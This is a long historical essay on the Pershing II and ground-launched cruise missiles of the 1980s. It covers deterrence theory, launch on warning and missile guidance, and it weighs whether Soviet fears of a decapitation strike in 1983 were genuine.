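# Pershing II, ground-launched cruise missiles and AI: fear of a first strike and the pressure to launch on warning

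## What do second strike, decapitation and launch on warning mean?

Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) were two nuclear missiles that the United States began to station in Western Europe in late 1983. Pershing II could reach its target within minutes. The cruise missile was slow, but it flew low enough to be hard to detect by radar. Soviet planners saw the two missiles as a means to destroy the Soviet command before it could order retaliation. A government with that fear has a reason to fire early, based only on radar and satellite data. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived this fear because it might help one nuclear-armed state find another's hidden missiles or break into its command networks. Much of the vocabulary for both cases comes from American strategists of the late 1950s, who were trying to work out what makes nuclear weapons an effective deterrent.

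Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an attack would do it more harm than good. In 1958, many people thought that hydrogen bombs on both sides would automatically deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had only ten old bombers with ten bombs, the Russians would be mad to attack. Albert Wohlstetter (1958) replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the think tank RAND, that the ten bombs matter only if they reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, the odds of one surviving so large an attack were about one in a million.

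So deterrence depends on a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive a first strike. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or command before the opponent can use them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compared a nuclear standoff to a gunfight in the Old West, where the revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. If each man could count on living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first. By the same reasoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

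By Schelling's arithmetic, large arsenals on both sides can be more stable than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to prevent retaliation. If it starts with 400, the attacker must aim two at each and needs more than 800. If it starts with 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. Schelling thought the calculation far too simple to justify an arms race, and it assumes that the attacker cannot see which missiles have been destroyed and aim again at the rest.

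### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Wohlstetter counted six hurdles for any retaliating force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, get a decision made and transmitted, reach enemy territory, pass the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment reduced the attacker's options for stopping retaliation to three: destroy the weapons, cut off the order to fire them, or intercept whatever is launched.

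A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. It depends heavily on accuracy, which analysts measure by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads fall. A miss of two or three miles makes little difference against a large city, as Schelling pointed out, but it may force the attacker to use several warheads against a single missile under reinforced concrete. Submarines and mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, survive by moving and hiding, and an attacker has to destroy practically all of them at once. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy said, so one that escapes is probably enough to deny the attacker any victory.

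A decapitation strike attacks leaders, command posts and communications to stop the order to retaliate. Its target is nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications a state uses to order or withhold a nuclear launch. In the United States, this includes more than 150 separate systems, by Lalwani's count. Part of it is early warning, which consists of the satellites, radars and computers that detect and assess a missile attack. Decapitation appeals to an attacker because it does not require finding any submarines. Wohlstetter recognised in 1958 that the platforms that hide best, at sea or in the air, are also the hardest for a president to reach once an enemy has jammed the radio and bombed the communication centres.

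Interception is the hardest of the three against a full arsenal. Lalwani thought American defences would probably stop a lone intercontinental missile, but that their hit rate would fall sharply against a barrage. A state that has lost most of its missiles to a first strike cannot fire a barrage, so other states worry about missile defence even when it works badly.

### Being safe and feeling safe

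Second-strike assurance, as the term is used here, is a state's own confidence that it could still retaliate after a first strike. Whether its weapons would actually survive depends on physical factors such as concrete, engines, sonar and geography. Assurance can fall even when the forces are safe, and it can stay high while an enemy secretly learns to track every submarine. A government that is wrongly confident is in more danger, but only one that fears losing its weapons feels pressure to launch early.

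Wohlstetter also argued that an aggressor picks the day and can study the victim's defences beforehand, so the victim's uncertainty about how many missiles are coming, or how accurate they are, alarms the victim without deterring the aggressor. A state may therefore fear an attack that its opponent knows would fail.

Schelling concluded from this that the United States should want Soviet retaliatory forces to be safe, and should want Moscow to be sure of it, because a Soviet leader worried about an American surprise attack is a danger to Americans. He thought the US Navy had to search as hard as it could for ways to detect submarines, but should also hope that no such methods existed.

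### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling worried about crisis instability, a condition in which each state gains by firing first if it thinks war is likely. A similar danger arises when a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may fire in self-defence because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

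In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether two rational players' fears of surprise attack could reinforce each other. In the first full model in the book version, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A side that attacks alone gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. As long as *h* is below 1, both sides prefer peace. Schelling then gave each side a probability, *P*, of attacking even though it should not, through madness, accident or a misreading of its own interests.

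If *h* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.2 for both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking while the other means to wait is worth 0.4, so both wait. If *P* rises to 0.8 for both, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack, though each would be better off under a binding promise to abstain. Schelling had been looking for a gradual spiral, but in this model the change is abrupt. The fear has no effect on either side's choice until *P* passes 1 − *h*, and then war is certain. Only one side needs to cross that threshold, because the other will attack in self-defence and the first, knowing this, will attack too.

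The formula also shows the effect of a new weapon. With *h* at 0.5, peace holds as long as each side puts the chance of an irrational attack below one half. If a new weapon makes surprise more profitable and raises *h* to 0.9, peace fails once that chance passes one in ten, even though neither side has become more hostile. The model assumes that both sides know the true value of *P*, which no government can, and Schelling allowed that people who merely believe in the spiral may "respond by exploding" regardless of the logic.

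If a state can visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or pay to improve the other side's alert system, it should therefore do so. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on the same vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### What a threatened state can do

A government that doubts its second strike has five broad choices, and every one of them is bad in some way.

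A state under attack can ride it out, absorbing the attack first and retaliating with what is left. By then leaders know the attack is real without relying on sensors, and they have time to think. According to a witness cited by William Burr (2001) in *Launch on Warning*, Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, angrily told a general that the United States would not fire on warning alone while he and Kennedy held office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to avoid doing so. That number suggests how expensive riding out an attack could be. The approach suits a state that can lose many missiles and still retaliate, and whose command will survive to give the order.

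Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands, so that the enemy's warheads hit empty silos. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff called this "launch under attack", and the Soviet and Russian term is a retaliatory-meeting strike (*otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*). Harold Brown, later President Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the mere possibility of such a launch would make an attack on American missile fields risky and unattractive, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Similarly, under President Reagan's guidance, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but Soviet planners should never be sure it would hold fire.

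Most objections to launch on warning concern the short time to decide and the risk of error. Radar in the early 1960s gave fifteen minutes' notice, and a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back. *The Strategy of Conflict* points out that a warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or an attacking plane for a seagull. For the same money, reducing one kind of mistake makes the other more likely. On 9 November 1979 American warning computers falsely showed a Soviet attack. Burr, who misdates the alarm to 1980, traces it to an exercise tape loaded into a computer and estimates that Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide. That same autumn William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, had argued unsuccessfully for dropping the launch-under-attack option from the war plan. He wrote that the sensors were not good enough and that the American missiles would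 hit empty Soviet silos anyway.

A third choice is to pre-delegate, giving commanders authority in advance to fire if they cannot reach the head of government. This makes a decapitation strike less useful to the attacker. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) revealed that President Eisenhower approved such instructions in late 1959. The commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The Joint Chiefs recognized the risk, and in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, they told each commander to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Schelling noted that even with perfect information, a delegate might not decide as a president would. Britain has a narrower arrangement,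 in which each of its missile submarines carries a sealed letter from the prime minister that the commander opens only after judging that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

Automating retaliation goes further by removing the human decision. Winter-Levy described the Soviet Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, as designed to trigger retaliation automatically once it registered the loss of the national command. An enemy who believes such a system would work gains little from killing the leadership. But if the system misreads its inputs, there may be no person in the chain to question the error.

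Last, the state can strike first. Wohlstetter thought sane leaders might see this as the smaller risk if they feared an attack or a disastrous defeat elsewhere and their opponent's forces were vulnerable. Striking first is ruinous against an opponent who can retaliate. When a secret 1963 study estimated that a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union would leave 30 million Americans dead or injured, Kennedy concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us".

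Weapons themselves can push a government toward these choices. In Schelling's view, a government that deploys missiles that are easy to destroy on the ground, and useful for little except attacking the other side's forces before they launch, is in effect announcing that it expects to shoot first. Wohlstetter discussed the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe. He wrote that missiles so near the enemy might be unable to retaliate and still be excellent for a surprise attack, and that "it might not be easy for the enemy to discern their purpose."

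### The missiles of 1979 and 1983

Twenty years later a Soviet missile, the SS-20, started the argument. It was mobile, carried several warheads, had greater range and accuracy than its predecessors, and directly threatened Western Europe. According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, Helmut Schmidt, then the West German chancellor, first drew wide attention to it in 1977. On 12 December 1979 NATO's ministers responded with what became known as the dual-track decision. NATO would deploy 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 GLCMs, each with a single warhead, and withdraw 1,000 older American warheads from Europe, while Washington would offer Moscow talks on limiting such missiles on both sides (NATO, 1979). The ministers feared that Soviet superiority in weapons of this range would expose a gap in NATO's possible responses and make its threats less believable. Moscow refused to negotiate on those terms.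 The Soviet spokesman Zamyatin said that NATO had "destroyed the basis for negotiations" (The Press, *Soviets reaffirm stand*, 1979).

Talks later began in Geneva but produced no agreement before the deployment date. In October 1983 several hundred thousand people protested in West Germany, where, Becker-Schaum writes, a human chain ran for about 108 kilometres from Ulm to Stuttgart. By 20 November the first cruise missiles had reached Greenham Common in England. In *America - Europe*, a diary of those years, Klaus Lanzinger wrote of "apocalyptic shivers" at their arrival. The Bundestag debated the deployment that week and approved it with the governing coalition's votes. Schmidt, by then out of office, still thought the missiles necessary but would not vote with the government because he believed Washington had not tried hard enough for a deal. During a speech by his party colleague Willy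 Brandt, Schmidt threw paper aeroplanes marked "Pershing II" around the chamber. When the first Pershing IIs arrived, the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine negotiations did not resume until 1985.

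## What could Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile do, alone and together?

Pershing II and the GLCM could both hit Soviet territory from Western Europe with great accuracy, but they flew very differently. Pershing II was a ballistic missile. Its two rocket stages threw the warhead above the atmosphere, and the warhead came down on the target minutes later. The GLCM was in effect a small pilotless jet whose flight could last more than two hours. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University tested both for the US forces, and *Test and Evaluation of Land-Mobile Missile Systems* (Mentzer, 1998) describes what the laboratory learned.

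Pershing II had a nominal range of 1,800 km, and its crew could set the warhead's yield between 5 and 80 kilotons. Its predecessor, Pershing 1a, had a range of only 740 km and carried up to 400 kilotons. The US Army kept the new missiles at three bases in south-western Germany. It reached the full planned force of 108 launchers at the end of 1985, two years after the crisis of 1983.

In *One Up on 1a*, Sankner and Norris (1984), two officers who had served in Pershing units, described a Pershing II platoon hidden in a forest that launches three missiles within eight minutes of a coded order. Each missile needed only a ten-foot gap in the branches overhead. With Pershing 1a, they wrote, the platoon leader would still be waiting to fire the first missile after eight minutes, and would need another 20 minutes to fire the other two.

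Of the 464 planned GLCMs, 160 were to go to Britain, 112 to Italy, 96 to West Germany and 48 each to Belgium and the Netherlands. Each launch vehicle carried four missiles. The GLCM had a range of 2,500 km and, like the Pershing II, an adjustable yield. Only 256 GLCMs were in place when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty abolished the GLCM, the Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20.

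### How Pershing II steered by radar

Before launch, a computer at battalion headquarters used digital maps of ground height and surface features to produce four pictures of how the target area would appear on radar, one for each band of altitude. The crew loaded these into the missile during the countdown.

For most of its flight, Pershing II relied on inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers measure changes in the missile's motion and a computer calculates its position from them. According to Shearer's *Development of Pershing II* (1980), the computer blew open the second-stage motor once the missile was fast enough to reach its target, and the re-entry vehicle, the nose section with the warhead, coasted on alone. The guidance equipment travelled with the warhead, whereas in Pershing 1a it stayed on the spent motor, so nothing could correct the warhead's path after separation.

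Back in the atmosphere, the re-entry vehicle pulled up and then down to lose speed and point its radar at the ground. According to Tsai (1996), *Introduction to the Scene Matching Missile Guidance Technologies*, a Chinese engineering paper, the radar then swept a circle in half a second at a height of 8 to 10 km, and the computer spent another half second comparing the result with the stored picture. The computer had to find where the live image, a grid of 128 by 128 points, fitted best inside the stored one, a grid of 256 by 256. Checking all 16,641 (129 × 129) possible positions, with 16,384 points to compare at each, would take about 270 million comparisons. Tsai inferred that the designers must have used a faster search and several processors at once.

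The best fit showed how far the warhead was off course, and its fins corrected the error. After three or four rounds of this, at about 900 m, it fell straight to the target. Tsai puts the CEP at about 30 m, compared with 400 m for the older missile.

Mentzer describes two ways this could fail. If the planners had the wrong coordinates, the stored picture was centred on the wrong place and the warhead went there. If the area had too few features to give a distinctive radar return, there was no match, and the missile was only as accurate as its inertial guidance. So the laboratory checked satellite imagery for every candidate target and rated the chance of a full match, a partial match or none. The missile's famous 30 m accuracy therefore depended on the target.

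### How the cruise missile followed the ground

A rocket booster pushed the GLCM out of its tube, then small wings snapped into place and a jet engine took over. According to Tsai, this family of missiles flies at 0.7 to 0.85 times the speed of sound, usually at a height of 60 m. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020) says the GLCM would enter hostile territory at about 15 m.

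Flying low kept the GLCM below the horizon of most radars. Over flat terrain, a radar at ground level can see an object flying at 60 m from about 32 km away. At 880 km/h, the missile covered that distance in a little over two minutes. A radar on a hill can see further, and one in an aircraft further still, but the GLCM also reflected very little of the radar signal.

By Tsai's figures, the cruise missile's inertial navigation system drifted about 0.9 km per hour of flight, which would amount to some 2 km by the end of a long mission. Terrain contour matching corrected this drift. Planners chose patches of uneven ground along the route and stored the heights of each patch as a grid. As the missile crossed a patch, a radar altimeter repeatedly measured the distance to the ground. Subtracting these distances from the missile's own altitude gave a line of ground heights. The computer then found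 the line in the stored grid that matched best, which showed where the missile had actually crossed.

In Tsai's example of a missile fired from a ship, the first patch is 8 to 10 km wide because the missile has drifted most after its long flight over water. Later patches come every 100 to 200 km and need to be only 2 or 3 km wide, since the missile drifts at most about 200 m between them. The missile flies a slightly zigzag course and has a CEP of about 30 m, as good as Pershing II's. The method works badly over a flat plain, where one line of heights looks much like the next, so planners had to route the missile over hillier ground.

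### What accuracy does to a buried target

A standard formula shows why a CEP of 30 m mattered so much. Let the lethal radius be the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. If misses scatter evenly in all directions around the aim point, the chance that one warhead destroys it is

P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, P is one half, by the definition of CEP. Because the ratio is squared, small gains in accuracy matter a good deal. The lethal radii here are illustrative.

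| Case | Lethal radius | CEP | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Pershing | 150 m | 400 m | 9% |
| Older Pershing, allowing for its larger warhead | 256 m | 400 m | 25% |
| Pershing II with a good radar match | 150 m | 30 m | nearly 100% |
| Pershing II against a very deep bunker | 20 m | 30 m | 27% |

Each of the older missiles had a 9% chance of destroying a bunker, so an attacker would need 24 of them for a 90% chance of destroying one. A bigger warhead does little to make up for poor accuracy, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Offsetting a thirteenfold difference in CEP would take a warhead more than 2,000 times as powerful.

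The formula assumes that the missile launches, flies and that its guidance finds a match. If one missile in five fails, P cannot exceed 80%, however good the guidance is. Very deep bunkers are a separate problem. In 1980 Shearer still expected Pershing II to carry a second type of warhead that would burrow into the ground before exploding, but the United States cancelled it that year.

The CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), a memorandum for the agency's acting director, judged that the missile could destroy buried command centres, intercontinental missile silos and nuclear warhead stores. It said, in effect, that the Soviet investment in hardened command posts would have been wasted.

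### Could Pershing II reach Moscow?

Pershing II almost certainly could not reach Moscow from its three bases. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), which contains the data that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged for the INF Treaty, lists the bases' coordinates. Measured along the Earth's surface, they are between about 2,025 and 2,040 km from Moscow, more than 200 km beyond the missile's nominal range.

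The launchers were mobile, however, and the treaty data also give the limits of the area where they could deploy. The north-eastern corner of that area, on the East German border, is about 1,800 km from Moscow. Missiles fired from there could perhaps have just reached the city, but the launchers would have been in the path of the first Warsaw Pact troops to cross the border. That would have been a strange place to start a surprise attack, though a cautious Soviet planner could not rule it out.

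According to the CIA memorandum, the higher figure of 2,500 km came from the contractor, which initially claimed the missile had the potential to fly that far, and the Soviets knew of this claim. The agency thought this range would put Moscow and "some sites up to the Urals" within reach. That was generous, because a missile flying 2,500 km from the German bases towards Moscow would land less than 500 km past the city, well short of the mountains. Tsai still gave 2,500 km as the missile's range in the 1990s. A later American intelligence review, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), accepted 1,800 km and concluded that Moscow had been out of range.

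Estimates of the flight time vary as well. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives six to eight minutes, and a 1983 KGB document quoted by the museum gives four to six for distant Soviet targets. On an ordinary ballistic arc, ignoring the Earth's curvature and the time spent under power, the flight lasts about √(2R/g), where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity. That gives ten minutes for 1,800 km and seven for the nearest Soviet territory, about 900 km from the base at Neu-Ulm. So six to eight minutes fits targets near the western border, while the KGB figure is too short for any Soviet target unless the missile flew an unusually flat path, which would have shortened its range.

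The warning time would have been shorter than the flight time, because radar has to detect a missile before anyone can react. The CIA estimated that radars on the Soviet border with Poland would first detect the missile eight to ten minutes before impact, and called that much warning "essentially useless".

### The case for a combined strike

The two missiles seem to make up for each other's weaknesses. Pershing II was fast but few in number, while the slower GLCM was numerous and hard to detect. In a combined attack, Pershing IIs would destroy command posts and early-warning radars in the opening minutes. Two of the large Soviet radars that faced west, at Skrunda in Latvia and Mukachevo in Ukraine, were well within range. The cruise missiles would then fly in through the gaps and destroy airfields, warhead stores and any remaining command bunkers. They would take about 2.3 hours to cover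 2,000 km at 880 km/h.

The problem with this scenario is the two-hour gap before the cruise missiles arrive. Once the first Pershing II has exploded, the Soviets know without radar that a war has begun, and they can launch their silo-based missiles within minutes. The cruise missiles can destroy those missiles in their silos only if the Pershings have disabled the whole command system, so that nobody can order a launch for more than two hours. The cruise missiles therefore add little to the attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation, which depends almost entirely on what the Pershings do in the first ten minutes.

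An attacker could instead launch the cruise missiles first and time them to land with the Pershing IIs. This removes the delay, but it puts hundreds of missiles in the air over Europe for two hours, when a report of even one from a radar, pilot, ship or spy near a base could reveal the attack.

The number of missiles on alert in peacetime was another limit. Mentzer writes that a Pershing battalion kept one of its four batteries on alert, which means nine missiles each, or 27 for the three battalions. Shearer explains that platoons off alert duty kept their missiles assembled but without warheads. Each cruise missile base was to have 16 missiles on alert, or 96 if all six planned bases had opened. A surprise attack in peacetime would have begun with about 120 of the planned 572 missiles. To use the rest, the Americans would have had to bring out warheads, fit them and send long convoys into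 the woods, and Soviet intelligence was watching for all of these steps.

### Disarming or decapitating

A first strike could aim to disarm the Soviet Union or only to decapitate it. The numbers rule out disarming.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had about 1,400 intercontinental missiles in silos. If the United States had deployed all 572 missiles and each had destroyed a silo, more than 800 silos would have remained, some holding missiles with ten warheads each. Most of the silos were also out of reach. Pershing II could cover the westernmost fields, chiefly those in Ukraine, but others stretched across the Urals and Kazakhstan into Siberia.

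The Soviet Union also had more than 60 missile submarines. Their northern bases, near Murmansk, were about 2,600 km from the Pershings, and their Pacific bases were much further away. Submarines at sea were safe from both weapons because both steered by maps of the ground. Even most of the SS-20s, the missiles NATO was responding to, would have survived. Of the 405 listed in the treaty data in 1987, 162 were in Siberia, and the other 243 could be driven out of their bases and hidden.

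Decapitation needs far fewer warheads, which is why 108 Pershing IIs could matter. The number needed depends on how many command posts there are. If each missile has an 80% chance of working, and always destroys its target when it does, an attacker firing five missiles at each of 20 posts has a better than 99% chance of destroying them all. With two missiles for each of 50 posts, the chance falls to 13%. Spare command posts, aircraft and vehicles that can take over would lower the chance further, and so would any bunker too deep for an 80-kiloton warhead.

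Headquarters and communications for Soviet forces facing Europe lay within 1,800 km, and the CIA thought that Soviet control over those forces would be at risk. But the most important targets were in and around Moscow, so the case for decapitation by Pershing II alone depends entirely on whether the missile could fly about 200 km farther, which is disputed.

The argument is stronger if Pershing II only opens the attack. American intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles could reach Moscow and the silos further east, and a few minutes of confusion among Soviet commanders might help them arrive before a reply. The CIA memorandum raised this possibility, suggesting that the Soviets might connect Pershing II with the MX, a new ten-warhead intercontinental missile, and with President Carter's directive on nuclear targeting, and see them together as a plan for a crippling first strike. Pershing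 II's performance does not rule out this use. But the larger American force would then cause most of the destruction, and that force existed with or without the missiles in Germany.

### What NATO said the missiles were for

NATO's ministers worried in 1979 about a gap in their strategy of flexible response. Under this strategy, the alliance would answer an attack at whatever level seemed necessary, including with nuclear weapons based in Europe, so that it would not have to choose at once between defeat and an all-out nuclear exchange. The day after the decision, the British government told Parliament that Soviet SS-20s and Backfire bombers were growing in number while NATO's equivalent forces were "increasing in age and vulnerability" (Hansard, 1979).

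Pershing II's history fits this account fairly well. Shearer writes that the army began the project to make warheads smaller. Older missiles needed large yields because they were less accurate, and better accuracy would let a commander destroy a military target with fewer civilian deaths. The army tested the radar guidance between 1974 and 1978 on a missile that still flew only about 740 km. The longer range came afterwards, in response to the SS-20 and the Backfire. So the range and precision that made Pershing II look so much like a decapitation weapon came from two separate decisions, and Shearer gives ordinary military reasons for both.

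Pershing II could still threaten a command system, and Mentzer names command and control centres as the kind of target it suited. The CIA memorandum observed that for 20 years a Soviet planner could hope that a limited nuclear war would stay in NATO countries and Eastern Europe. With Pershing II in Germany, such a war would probably reach the Soviet Union right away. NATO wanted Moscow to expect this, because the prospect should deter an attack. But to a Soviet officer worried about surprise, the missile looked like a faster way to strike his headquarters.

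The Americans worked hard to make the missiles able to survive an attack. In a large exercise in 1977, Pershing 1a units found that they could not move between hiding places nearly as often as their plans required, and that the noise of their generators led enemy commandos to them. The army changed its methods, and cruise missile crews later learned to run silently on batteries. Once dispersed in the forest, the launchers had a fair chance of surviving to retaliate. But in peacetime nearly all the Pershing IIs sat at three known bases and their alert sites, where a few Soviet warheads could have destroyed them before they moved.

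## Did Soviet leaders believe the missiles were meant for a first strike?

Soviet leaders often called Pershing II and the GLCM first-strike weapons. They had a reason to exaggerate, because frightened voters in Western Europe might still refuse the missiles. In late December 1982 the CIA's acting director asked what worried Moscow about Pershing II. The head of the agency's arms control staff replied in a memorandum that the concerns were the missile's range, its short flight time and its ability to destroy buried targets such as command posts.

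The author thought Moscow's public complaints about range and flight time were sincere, but that Moscow also used them "as a cover for the third point". Moscow stressed range most because ordinary people easily understood it. The memorandum does not explain why Moscow needed a cover, but a government has little reason to publicize that its bunkers may no longer protect it. Moscow may therefore have played down its most important fear in public.

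Soviet officials were franker among themselves. In October 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the new missiles were "means for a first strike, the 'decapitation strike'", according to a record that the National Security Archive (2018) highlighted. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence department, later explained this view by saying that Pershing II could not reach most Soviet missiles, so its only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. He was right that it could not reach most Soviet missiles, but it almost certainly could not reach Moscow either.

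Soviet leaders could have thought the missiles were suited to a first strike without expecting one. People who argue about whether the Soviet "war scare" of 1983 was real often have different claims in mind. One is that Soviet leaders feared the United States was gradually gaining the ability to destroy their command. Another is that they feared an attack within weeks. A third is that they were ready to strike first themselves.

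### The case for real fear

The main official argument that the fear was real is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought the balance of power had turned against them and an American first strike was becoming more likely, perhaps under cover of a training exercise.

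The Soviet Union did have weaknesses. None of its long-range bombers was ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18 per cent of its missile submarines were on patrol or on their way to patrol. Spies inside the US Navy had shown Moscow how well the Americans could track those submarines. By 1983, new radars and satellites had increased the warning time for an intercontinental missile attack from about 13 minutes to about 30. But the Soviets calculated that Pershing II would cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, less than before the improvements began.

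The panel also cited American computer simulations in which the Soviet Union, if it rode out a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its military objectives required. About 1,500 warheads should still be enough to deter any sane attacker, but a general whose war plan needed 6,100 would see a disaster. Soviet second-strike assurance could therefore fall a long way even though the country could still retaliate with devastating force.

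Soviet forces were also changing out of public view. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By October 1980 they could launch within three hours, and at some point between 1982 and 1985, within 20 minutes. In January 1983 the armed forces added an alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. A tractor plant at Chelyabinsk built tank chassis for the first time since the Second World War, and the army stopped helping with the harvest.

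William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent President Reagan a list of such changes in June 1984 and argued that they cost too much to be mere bluster. His warning staff also thought Pershing II had made the Soviets less confident that they could detect a sudden attack. Casey's argument about cost is a good one, but it does not establish why the Soviets made the changes. Higher readiness is as useful to a country that expects ten years of rivalry with a stronger opponent as it is to one that fears an attack next month.

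The timing also shows that the missiles did not start the fear, though they made it more definite. The submarine changes began more than three years before the first Pershing II arrived. In February 1980 Ustinov listed NATO's missile decision as one part of an aggressive American policy, along with the delay in ratifying the SALT II arms treaty and a naval build-up in the Persian Gulf.

### What RYaN collected

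In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB (the Soviet security and intelligence service), told a closed meeting of officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", including preparations for a nuclear strike. The effort that followed became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

The idea behind it was reasonable, because NATO would have to prepare an attack and spies might notice. Radar would give only a few minutes' notice of a Pershing II. In a directive of February 1983, KGB headquarters warned that the missile's short flight time made warning especially difficult. It also estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike itself, so if spies could detect that decision, Soviet leaders would have days of warning instead of minutes.

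The directive gave KGB stations in NATO countries seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They also had to watch missile depots and communication lines, which were more likely to reveal preparations for an attack. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

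By 1986 the list had grown to 292 signs, as Schaefer, Jones and Fischer show from East German files in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. The signs fell into five groups: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. Some were quite sensible, such as movements of the two aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war. Officers were also to look for odder signs, such as an unusually full car park at the White House, officials leaving dinners abruptly and the mass slaughter of livestock.

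A list this long is bound to produce false alarms. The East Germans thought they could monitor 226 of the signs to some degree. Suppose each sign had a 2 per cent chance of appearing in any fortnight for an innocent reason, independently of the others. An average fortnight would then produce four or five warning signs, and only about one fortnight in a hundred would produce none.

Headquarters made this worse by rewarding alarming reports. The London station sent in a story about a local campaign for blood donors, and in March 1984 Moscow praised it as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common as a top-priority cable. According to the Advisory Board, none of the London officers working on these reports believed an attack was near. They sent what Moscow wanted, and their reports alarmed Moscow, which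 then asked for more.

### How VRYAN scored the balance of forces

The panel also described a KGB computer model called VRYAN, whose added V stands for the Russian word for "surprise". Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive overall superiority, and the model was meant to show when that point was near. About 200 employees fed it political, economic and military data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and natural resources. The model used tens of thousands of weighted items, which its designers had reportedly based on the factors they considered decisive in the Second World War.

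American power always counted as 100. The designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and comfortably safe at 70. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

The real weights are not public. With invented ones, a score of this kind might work as follows:

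| Component | Weight | Soviet strength at first (US = 100) | Soviet strength later (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 50% | 40 | 30 |
| Armed forces | 30% | 90 | 90 |
| Science and technology | 20% | 30 | 20 |
| Weighted score | | 53 | 46 |

The score falls by seven points although the armed forces are as strong as before. The drop might matter in a long war decided by industrial output, like the one the designers had studied, but it has little bearing on whether enough missiles would survive a first strike. A country that scored 45 could have a fully secure second-strike force, while one that scored 90 could keep all its missiles where a single attack would destroy them.

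The Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union, reportedly received the model's results once a month. The panel suspected that the model appealed to Politburo members because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The panel could not tell how much the results influenced decisions.

### The case against

American intelligence agencies had rejected most of this in 1984. In two estimates, in May and August, they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. They saw no sign that Soviet forces as a whole were preparing for combat, and they found a separate, ordinary explanation for each unusual action. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the May estimate, thought the CIA knew Soviet military "cook books" well enough to recognise real preparations. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) quotes him as saying the Soviets were "just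 rattling their pots and pans".

Moscow certainly had a motive for sounding alarmed. It had assured its allies that it would prevent the deployment, and it ran a long campaign to turn Western Europeans against the missiles. Talk of approaching war helped the peace movement and made Reagan look reckless. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), by a CIA historian, argues that the fear was mostly genuine but also finds that the Kremlin exploited it for domestic purposes.

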